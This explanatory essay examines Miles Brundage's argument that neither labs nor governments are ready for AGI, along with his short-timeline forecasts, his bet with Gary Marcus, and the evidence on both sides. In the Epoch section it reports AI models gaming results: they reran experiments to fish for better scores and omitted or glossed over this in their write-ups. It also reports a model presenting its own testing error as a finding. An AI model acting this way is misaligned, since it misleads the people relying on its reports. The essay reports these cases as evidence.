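# Miles Brundage's argument that society is unready for AGI and that AI policy is urgent

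## What does Brundage mean when he says the world is not ready for AGI?

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 until October 2024. He argues that AI will surpass people at nearly all cognitive work within a few years, and that neither the companies building it nor the governments responsible for overseeing them are ready. He has made this case mostly in his Substack newsletter, beginning with his post on why he resigned.

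Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can do, depending on the definition. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, defines it as a system that performs every cognitive task as well as a person or better. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An AI could meet OpenAI's definition and still fail at many tasks that people aren't paid to do. "Timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach one of these levels, and people with "short" timelines expect it within a few years.

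Brundage joined OpenAI as a research scientist on its policy team, became Head of Policy Research, and finished as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the company's executives and board. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outside experts probe a model for flaws and dangers. They also drove the first several "system cards", the reports on risks and testing that OpenAI publishes with its models. On October 23, 2024 he announced that he would leave that Friday. Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, asked himself how OpenAI and the world were doing on AGI readiness, and replied that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". Nor, he added, is the world. (A frontier lab, or frontier AI company, is one that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time.)

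### Readiness without a finish line

Brundage doesn't much like the term AGI. He calls it "overloaded" and thinks it encourages a binary picture, in which AGI is absent one day and present the next. His team had been developing a framework of "levels of AI" instead. This was probably an extension of the scale OpenAI had made public that July, which Goldman (2024) covered in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. So when Brundage writes "ready for AGI", he roughly means ready to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern" AI systems that are "increasingly capable".

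The definition refers to "increasingly capable" AI, so readiness has no endpoint. A company could handle this year's model well and still be unready for next year's. The definition also covers much more than accidents and misuse, since "beneficially" concerns who gains from AI and who loses.

Brundage divides readiness into a company's readiness to steward powerful capabilities and society's readiness to manage them, including by regulating the companies.

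In Brundage's account, a company's readiness depends largely on its culture and processes. Regulation determined little of what frontier companies decided in 2024, so the decisions fell to the people who worked there. He therefore told OpenAI's staff to take seriously how their actions and statements shape the organization, because the habits they form around today's products will remain when the company has far more powerful AI. He had also told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, but he did not publish that list. The public evidence for his claim about companies is therefore thin. Outsiders know that a well-placed insider saw substantial gaps, but they cannot check whether anyone has closed them.

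Brundage doesn't expect companies to become ready for AGI on their own, because safety takes time and money, while much of the harm from skimping on it falls on other people. Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies would each spend three extra months on testing if the other did the same. Neither can check whether the other is testing, and either could promise to test and later change its mind. Each has reason to suspect the other of skipping the tests, so both skip them. Brundage grants that commercial incentives encourage some kinds of safety, but he thinks it irresponsible to rely on them when a risk is ambiguous, new, spread thinly over many people, or very unlikely but enormous.

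So a ready society needs rules that change those incentives. It also needs a way for companies to show that their systems are safe without revealing their secrets, a problem Brundage compares to verifying arms control agreements. And it needs officials who can follow developments in AI. As modest examples, he says Congress should properly fund the US AI Safety Institute, so that the government can think clearly about AI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency, so that someone in government knows where advanced AI chips go after they leave the country.

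In Brundage's view, one very careful company would not make society ready, because dozens of companies would have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years at most. He also argued that if democracies treat AI as a race against autocracies, they increase the chances of corner-cutting and of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He thought Western countries would very likely stay ahead of China, but that cooperation would still be essential because autocratic countries have enough computing hardware and know-how to build very sophisticated systems of their own. He knew that many people find this view naive.

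Brundage's idea of readiness also covers the economy, so a society could prevent every AI catastrophe and still be unready. He thought it likely that within years, not decades, AI could produce enough growth for anyone to retire early and live well, provided that governments distribute the gains fairly. Before then, he expected a period in which AI automates remote work first and people who badly want jobs struggle to find them. In his view, nobody has prepared for this politically or culturally.

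### Unready now, or off track?

Brundage attached two qualifications to the claim, and both change how alarming it is.

He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial. This makes the claim more credible, since a company gains little by agreeing that it is unprepared for its own product. It also makes the claim less dramatic. A company that expects to build something in the future can cheerfully admit that it isn't ready for it *today*. (The leaders did not put their agreement on record in the post, either, though Sam Altman, the chief executive, was among the many people who commented on a draft.)

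Brundage also distinguished being unready now from being off track to be ready in time. He declined to judge whether the world was on track, saying it depended on how safety and security culture develop, how regulation changes companies' incentives, and facts nobody yet knew about AI capabilities and the difficulty of making AI safe. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

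Brundage's statement that the world is not ready for AGI is weaker than it seems. In October 2024, he had not yet made the worrying claim that readiness is growing too slowly relative to AI capability.

### Why he left, and how others read it

Brundage gave several overlapping reasons for leaving OpenAI and would not rank them. He lacked time for research he considered important. So many people scrutinized OpenAI's publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He accepted that companies may reasonably restrict what their researchers publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies. But he said that for him "the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and for other people to see him that way. Finally, he felt he had already given the executives and the board much of the advice he had to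 give.

The AGI Readiness team ended when Brundage left. Its economists, who had been a sub-team until shortly before, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The other members joined different teams, and Brundage worked on handing some projects to Mission Alignment, a new group that Joshua Achiam was building.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, called the breakup of the readiness team a further sign of OpenAI's shifting focus on safety. He noted that Brundage's resignation followed those of Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman, Mira Murati and Jan Leike earlier that year, and that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had already left by August. He also speculated that losing the economists to Chatterji finally prompted Brundage to resign, after OpenAI had narrowed his job over the years and given parts of his field to senior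 political hires. Nothing in Brundage's post confirms this.

Brundage's own account is much milder. He called the position essentially his dream job and thought that many or most people with the chance to work at OpenAI should take it. He said his remarks on neglected safety were not about OpenAI in particular. A company spokesperson told Meyer that OpenAI was excited to follow Brundage's work. OpenAI also offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, and would have no right to review what he published. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

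Employees have reasons to be polite about their employer, and Brundage's comments became sharper after he left OpenAI. In March 2025, Nolan reported, he accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, a language model it had released in stages in 2019. OpenAI now attributed that caution to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, who had taken part in the discussions about the release, said that none of the caution rested on that belief. He was more bothered by the burden of proof he saw in OpenAI's new account, under which a company keeps releasing systems unless someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". In January 2026, when he launched a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, he told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute,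 calls for independent safety audits*, that he had learned from his years at OpenAI that companies "kind of write their own rules".

What happened to the remains of his team gives pessimists further evidence. OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Within about sixteen months, the company had broken up both the readiness team and the group that was to inherit some of its projects. Achiam became "chief futurist" and had left by August 2026, as had the heads of safety systems and of ethics. The economists ran into limits on publishing, as Brundage had. At least two employees reportedly quit over restrictions on unwelcome findings, and one of them wrote internally that the team was working more or less as OpenAI's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring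 Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which drew on reporting by WIRED.

Not every departure is a protest, though. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the summer's departures mainly to strategy ahead of an expected stock market listing, and one of its sources considered them an overdue removal of weak leaders. The dispute over OpenAI's character is mostly irrelevant to Brundage's readiness claim, because he said that *no* frontier lab was ready.

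### Why the date came to matter

Whether the world is on track depends on how much time is left, but Brundage has not always cared about timelines. In 2022, while at OpenAI, he wrote an essay telling effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, that forecasting AGI was probably overrated. Many of them were putting much effort into it at the time.

His main argument was that the date rarely changes what anyone should do. Plans for AGI in one year would differ from plans for AGI in a hundred, but he thought they would be mostly the same across the range of dates that informed people took seriously. Whether AGI is ten years away or thirty, developers should assess risks more rigorously, companies should coordinate on safety, and governments should get serious regulation started. He also noted that he and his colleagues had been confident, correctly,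 that language and image generation would improve a lot between 2020 and 2022. This didn't help them prepare much, because people still had to examine each system as it came, and some of the risks were impossible to anticipate.

A commenter objected that the value of slow projects depends on when AGI arrives. If there is an even chance of AGI within twenty years, a technology that takes thirty years to become useful will more likely than not come after AGI. Brundage conceded that some very expensive projects, such as funding a preferred AI lab, could depend more on timelines than the policy work he had in mind.

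In his resignation post, Brundage partly changed his mind. He still holds that many good policies are "fairly independent of the exact timeline", but he now adds that most politicians won't act unless they perceive the situation as urgent. His example is COVID, which arrived after years of warnings about pandemic preparedness.

In 2022, Brundage believed that existing AI was already striking enough to motivate sensible policy, so there was no special need to get into the details of AGI. His 2024 position makes sense only if that belief turned out to be false, or at least not true enough to move a legislature. The date of AGI then determines whether anybody enacts the right policies, though still not which policies are right.

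This also helps explain why he wanted to be outside the industry. When employees of AI companies say that AI is moving fast, many listeners dismiss it as hype from people with something to sell. Brundage expected to lose some inside information by leaving, but he thought public evidence was enough to justify urgency, and that what the labs had was not far ahead of what anyone could use.

The new position has risks. If lawmakers act because they expect AGI within three years and it doesn't arrive, they may repeal policies that were worth having on any timeline. Advocates who need urgency to persuade people may also be tempted to exaggerate it. As a safeguard, Brundage says advocates should convey urgency only to the extent that it is real, and support it with quantitative evaluations of AI capabilities and extrapolations from them. He also admits that policy might move slowly even if forecasting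 became very rigorous, so he wanted to study why people treated some past threats as urgent and not others.

Two months after resigning, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI that exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain" within the next few years. He wanted dramatic improvements in companies' safety culture and in government expertise by the end of 2025. By early 2026, he no longer treated whether the world was on track as an open question. He wrote in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that the United States was "running well behind" on the regulation he had called for and that policymakers needed to "feel the heat".

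## Why does he expect AI to surpass people within a few years?

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Brundage published "Time's Up for AI Policy" the same day. He took the announcement as clear evidence that superhuman coding and mathematics would arrive much sooner than many people expected. He also predicted superhuman legal and medical reasoning, and eventually automated employees that could quickly learn nearly any job a person can do on a computer.

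He wrote the post as a "starter kit" of videos, links and intuitions, and he didn't set out the argument formally. It has roughly five premises:

1. Scaled-up deep learning has worked much better than people expected.
2. With enough trial and error, AI can outperform people at any well-defined task.
3. Reinforcement learning, agents that operate computers, larger datacenters and AI that does AI research will extend this progress without a major new paradigm.
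4. The industry won't run out of ideas, chips or energy.
5. There is no ceiling at the human level.

These are his grounds for calling AI that exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain "almost certain" within the next few years.

### How the steps work

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, which Brundage compares to knobs. A language model starts training by guessing the next word in text from the internet. After each guess, the training program turns the knobs slightly to make the right word more likely. Over many guesses, the model picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning, because these improve its guesses. "Scaling" means doing this with more knobs, text and computing power.

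A model that only imitates human writing might level off near human skill, but reinforcement learning offers a way past that level. The model tries a math problem over and over, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can find methods that no person has used. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had already learned Go entirely from games against itself and become far stronger than any human player.

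In December 2024, companies had barely begun to scale up reinforcement learning on language models. Brundage expected them to do so within "months to a small number of years at the very most". They would combine it with agents that use a computer as a person does, so models could practice office work as well as exam questions. Larger datacenters would supply the computing power. AI would also do a growing share of AI research, which would speed up further progress. He thought this would take thousands of people and many experiments and bug fixes, but no fundamentally new idea.

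The premise about ideas, chips and energy is partly a political forecast. Brundage wrote that the industry might have run out of energy without government action, but he expected the Trump administration and Congress to prevent that. He made exceptions for a war over AI and for a catastrophe that provokes a government crackdown.

### How much work is "well-defined"?

Brundage doesn't say what makes a task well-defined. He probably means that a person or program can reliably check whether an attempt succeeded, since learning by trial and error requires a score. Proving a theorem is well-defined in this sense, but deciding which theorem is worth proving isn't obviously so.

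On this reading, the premise has held up extremely well. In January 2026, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. It was less clear whether the agents could explain their work well enough to write the papers. In July, several AI systems also earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where every model had failed the sixth problem a year earlier. The results on open questions also bear on the premise about ceilings, because in this field, at least, AI has gone beyond what people had already worked out.

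Software shows similar growth, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures with the "time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks and has an AI agent attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve relating the time a task takes the professionals to the agent's chance of success, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

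The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. o3, the model that prompted Brundage's post, reached 1 hour 32 minutes (tdo, *tdko's Shortform*, 2025). By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold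 increases. If so, the gains since March 2025 were harder to make than the ones just before them.

But time horizons mostly measure performance on the kind of task that Brundage's premise already covers. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that it designs its tasks to be self-contained, well-specified and automatically scorable, and that most jobs don't consist of such tasks. The agents it tested did worse on messier work. METR also compares them with a new hire or freelancer who has little background knowledge of the project and is slower than an experienced employee. A horizon of 27 hours is strong evidence for the premise about well-defined tasks but much weaker evidence about "nearly every cognitive domain".

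The models did badly when METR added tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In August, Planned Obsolescence likewise found that AI was well ahead of the publication's forecasts in mathematics but nowhere near organizing a 100-guest wedding by itself. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the group's standard for employees.

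The difference may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google reported about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Brundage had anticipated part of this objection. He granted that some tasks are easier than others to frame as reinforcement learning problems, but insisted that "nothing doable on a computer is safe". He also noted that models increasingly get their feedback from other AI models. That might make it possible to train models on messy work, since an AI judge could score a research proposal that no program can check. But the model would learn to satisfy the judge, so the judge must be able to recognize good work. METR's result on philosophical arguments suggests that AI was still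 weak at some judgments of this kind in late 2026. The step from "any well-defined task" to "nearly every cognitive domain" remains the weakest part of the argument.

### Has progress needed a new paradigm?

Reinforcement learning has improved AI as Brundage expected, though more gradually than some people predicted. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that a massive scale-up would bring time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently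 because of reasoning models. METR's latest doubling time is shorter still, at about 110 days.

The premise also includes AI that does AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

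The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each category, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade, so Anthropic was using its own product to evaluate that product's work. Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators to check such figures.

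If Claude's 26% share of the work took no time and everything else continued at its old pace, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But that estimate leaves out any time Claude saves on the tasks it doesn't lead.

METR tried to estimate the effect on progress directly. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. That is close to what Brundage predicted, but outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found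 most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A small experiment gives a more transparent number for one narrow task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task has an easily checked score, so the result has the same limitation as the time horizons. METR (2026) also evaluated a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development. AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Brundage expected, but people still do part of the work.

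### Chips and the lesson of DeepSeek

The premise about chips has held so far, though growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over two years, quarterly sales would grow about sixfold at the new rate, compared with 36-fold at the old one. These figures don't show whether ideas or energy will last.

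Brundage argued in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, a post of February 2, 2025, that computing power also goes further over time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed many Americans by releasing R1, a reasoning model that he called the most capable open source model then available. Brundage replied that R1 continued a pattern he had watched since 2018. In his view, building AI that matches and then exceeds people takes only "scale", meaning millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing and data, and "skill", meaning dozens to hundreds of talented scientists and engineers.

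He supported this with OpenAI's experience. Each time it reached a new level of performance, others matched it within a few years at most, and typically within months. They usually spent much less, because they could build on techniques that researchers had published. The companies with the most computing power also benefited from these savings, and OpenAI eventually cut the price of access to its models by more than 90%. Brundage concluded that superhuman AI would be cheaper to build than most people think, and that the United States would not have a monopoly on it.

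If he is right, the forecast doesn't depend on any one company, because several others would continue if OpenAI ran into trouble. The evidence supports the claim about monopoly better than the claim about cost. Rivals have repeatedly copied existing capabilities for less money, but nobody in February 2025 had built broadly superhuman AI for them to copy. Brundage also allowed that the leader might pull far ahead if automated engineers set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. In that case, China could still have very powerful systems even in second place.

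### How sure should he have been?

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. "Enough trial and error" could mean a month of training or thirty years. The premises give reasons to expect AI to keep improving, but a claim about the "next few years" also needs an estimate of how fast. For that, Brundage relied mostly on how quickly recent models had followed one another. Three months later, METR published its time-horizon trend, which is much better evidence of speed.

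He admitted that he had no "airtight argument". This doesn't contradict "almost certain", because people are almost certain of many things they can't prove, but the phrase leaves very little room for doubt. Suppose the argument needs all five premises, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all five hold is then only 59%. To reach 95%, each premise would need a probability of about 99%. (AI could surpass people even if a premise failed, so this tests the argument and not the conclusion.)

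Brundage also gave no date or probabilities for particular years. "A few years" from December 2024 could mean 2027 or 2030, so a reader can't tell when his prediction would have failed. He came closer to a testable forecast soon afterwards, in a bet with the AI critic Gary Marcus.

He had once been much stricter with himself. In early 2017, before he joined OpenAI, he published forecasts with deadlines and confidence levels, and a year later he graded them. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, counted seven of eleven as true. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores .25. Brundage scored .22, which he called "slightly better than chance but not great". (His sum includes a forecast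 that he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is .21.)

He overestimated progress in all four of the forecasts he got wrong. For example, he gave a 60% chance that AI would essentially solve speech recognition in 2017, and a 70% chance that it would clearly beat people at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a lot of exploration. He pointed out that some of his forecasts had no upper limit, so they couldn't have been wrong by underestimating progress. He also preferred to err slightly toward overestimating it, because he thought underestimating it was more dangerous.

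He made his best forecasts by extending a numerical trend. He predicted that the best AI system's median score across dozens of Atari games would rise from roughly 150% of a professional tester's level to between 300% and 500%, and it reached 434%. Much of the gain came from extra computing power, since the best result he knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%. This fits his later view that scaling up AI systems makes them more capable.

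One year of forecasts is weak evidence about a judgment he made seven years later, and forecasters can also underestimate progress. Planned Obsolescence estimated that AI was reaching its 2026 milestones 30% to 50% faster than it had predicted in January. Brundage's diagnosis of his errors is more useful. He concluded that on speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge, he had deferred too much to a few experts who were bullish about AI, and he resolved to seek out skeptics.

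In "Time's Up for AI Policy", he asks readers to defer to bullish experts. The heads of AI companies say that fast progress will continue, and he tells those who suspect hype, "please, please trust me — it's not". The executives may be sincere, but presumably so were the experts who misled him in 2017. Sincere people can all make the same mistake, especially in an industry that attracts those who already expect fast progress.

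Brundage's better answer was that nobody needed to trust insiders, because they had no secret insight and the evidence was "now all in the open". That claim is harder to defend in late 2026, when the most informative evidence about AI-led research at Anthropic is confidential.

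## How do skeptics of short timelines answer him?

Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for criticizing generative AI, answered Brundage directly with a bet. Most other skeptics of short timelines dispute fast progress in general, and their arguments apply to Brundage only where he relies on the assumptions they attack.

### Addressed to Brundage: the Marcus bet

Marcus and Brundage published the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024, ten days after "Time's Up for AI Policy". Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The judges won't rule before then, so the grades below are provisional.

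| | Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists and jokes, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | Arguable |
| 2 | Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| 3 | Write engaging obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* length and quality, without obvious hallucinations | Arguable |
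| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Arguable |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | Arguable |
| 6 | Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or from conversations with a non-expert | Arguable |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement | Unmet |
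| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | Unmet |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Arguable |
| 10 | Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

Marcus and Brundage choose the judges by mutual agreement, and the judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges decide whether a task is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so AI can pass a task that no company has attempted. People may tailor a system somewhat to each task, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention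 to robotics.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. If *p* is his chance of winning, he breaks even when 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), so *p* is 10/11, or about 91%. Each man has promised to donate his own sum whoever wins, so the bet determines who chooses the charities for all $22,000. According to a note in the post, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

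To take these odds, Brundage had to be confident that AI could do some very hard tasks. Even if AI passes the seven others, he wins only if it also produces prize-level books, prize-level screenplays or Nobel-caliber discoveries. To expect to break even, he must be at least 91% sure that AI will manage at least one of those three by the end of 2027. If it fails both writing tasks, it must pass everything else, including the discoveries.

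Other forecasters were far less confident. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 17% chance for Brundage, based on 54 forecasters, which implies fair odds of about five to one against him. But that forecast is nearly two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

### How the ten tasks stand

The reading comprehension task is probably the easiest. At the end of 2025, Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass it (*2025 in AI predictions*), and models have improved a lot since. The film task is harder to judge because it also requires an AI to follow images, sound and comic timing.

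The evidence on games is strong but mixed. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty, but the game is well known, so the models may have read advice about it. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a complex board game that AI couldn't master and suggested that models struggle to learn from experience. That was before Astra's release, but playing "almost any new video game" is a demanding standard.

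The ten person-weeks allowed are enough to build a program that looks up every case cited in a legal brief, so invented cases shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Judges would still have to find the briefs persuasive. The obituaries are harder to check, because details about someone's childhood may not be in any database.

AI has become much better at programming, but the bet requires code without bugs. The newsletter Latent Space tested Astra on practical work and called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers", but capable human engineers routinely leave bugs in 10,000 lines of code. METR's time horizons don't settle the question either, because they describe tasks that a model completes only half the time. One reader of Marcus and Brundage also complained that the difficulty depends on the program, since a compiler is much harder to write than a website.

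Neither writing task looks close. A milestone in *hurtling through 2026* required an original text adventure or visual novel, made from a one-paragraph prompt, that was as good as the best existing ones. Two AI models assessed the milestone and agreed that it was "pretty clearly not met yet". This evidence is indirect because a game isn't a book, but the milestone is probably easier to reach than a Pulitzer.

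Brundage's best case for the discoveries is in mathematics, where OpenAI says that Astra helped solve long-standing open problems. For these to count, the judges would have to accept mathematics as science, decide that answering a famous question can shift a paradigm, and be satisfied that people did little of the work.

The proof task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI must now translate 20 papers from different fields, and the proofs may rely only on mathematics that is in existing formal libraries or close to them. It has to get all 20 right. An AI with a 95% success rate on each paper would pass only about 36% of the time if it had one attempt at each. But a proof checker shows at once when a translation fails, so the AI can try again. People must still confirm that each formal statement has the same meaning as the paper's theorem.

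If the writing tasks stay unmet, Brundage needs all eight of the others to win. If each had an independent 95% chance, his chance of winning would be about 66%. The chances aren't independent, since one very good model could pass many of the tasks, and that raises the figure. He also has a year left. Even so, 91% looks too high.

Losing the bet wouldn't refute everything Brundage believes. Several readers objected that Nobel-caliber science goes well beyond AGI, and they are right that AI could do most cognitive work and still write mediocre screenplays. But Brundage had predicted AI that exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain, so it is fair to test that claim against the best people. Another reader worried that somebody could produce a hundred briefs and submit the only good one. The bet's terms require reliability for the novel, the code and the proofs, but mostly leave it to the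 judges for the other tasks.

Some readers commenting on Brundage's resignation at Obsolete were blunter. They called regulation premature and compared AGI readiness to safety planning for fusion power plants. One admired Brundage but thought that systems based on language models would never reach human-level AGI, which left "at least a couple of decades" to prepare. These comments are anonymous and offer little argument.

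### General skepticism: checkable tasks and messy work

A stronger objection is that AI is superb at tasks with checkable answers, but that this skill does not carry over to most work. Epoch AI ran two tests relevant to this objection.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) tested whether AI could invent a better way to train AI. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, and told them to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, they used SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, and neither model had seen the paper.

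On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Owen and Bye lowered this to 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Fable's technique didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and the transcripts show that they recognized what they were doing. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left its own reruns out. A person would therefore have to check all of the work, which would use up some of the time that AI saves.

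GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably learned about SDPO in training. They still didn't match it, so the difficulty wasn't only in having the idea.

This result is awkward for Brundage because the task was well-defined, with a numerical score, and the models still fell far short after thousands of dollars' worth of trial and error. But Owen and Bye compared the models with a single published success, and most human researchers given the same budget probably wouldn't have invented SDPO either.

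For Epoch's second test, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models may have met the easier requirements first, so this doesn't mean that AI was 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

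Hong published another round in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, still below the employee standard, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The models tended to stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a problem for Brundage's hope that AI judges can supply feedback where no program can check the answer.

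The best reply is that AI is improving at messy work too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, including architecture, video and graphic design, to a standard a paying client would accept. At its release, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8%, about six times as many, though that still leaves about five in six that AI can't complete.

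Forecasters can't simply extend this growth, because AI may affect its own rate of progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, is more cautious. It notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The evidence on messy work makes "almost certain" look too strong, but it gives little support to anyone who expects progress to stop.

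### General skepticism: adoption and dates

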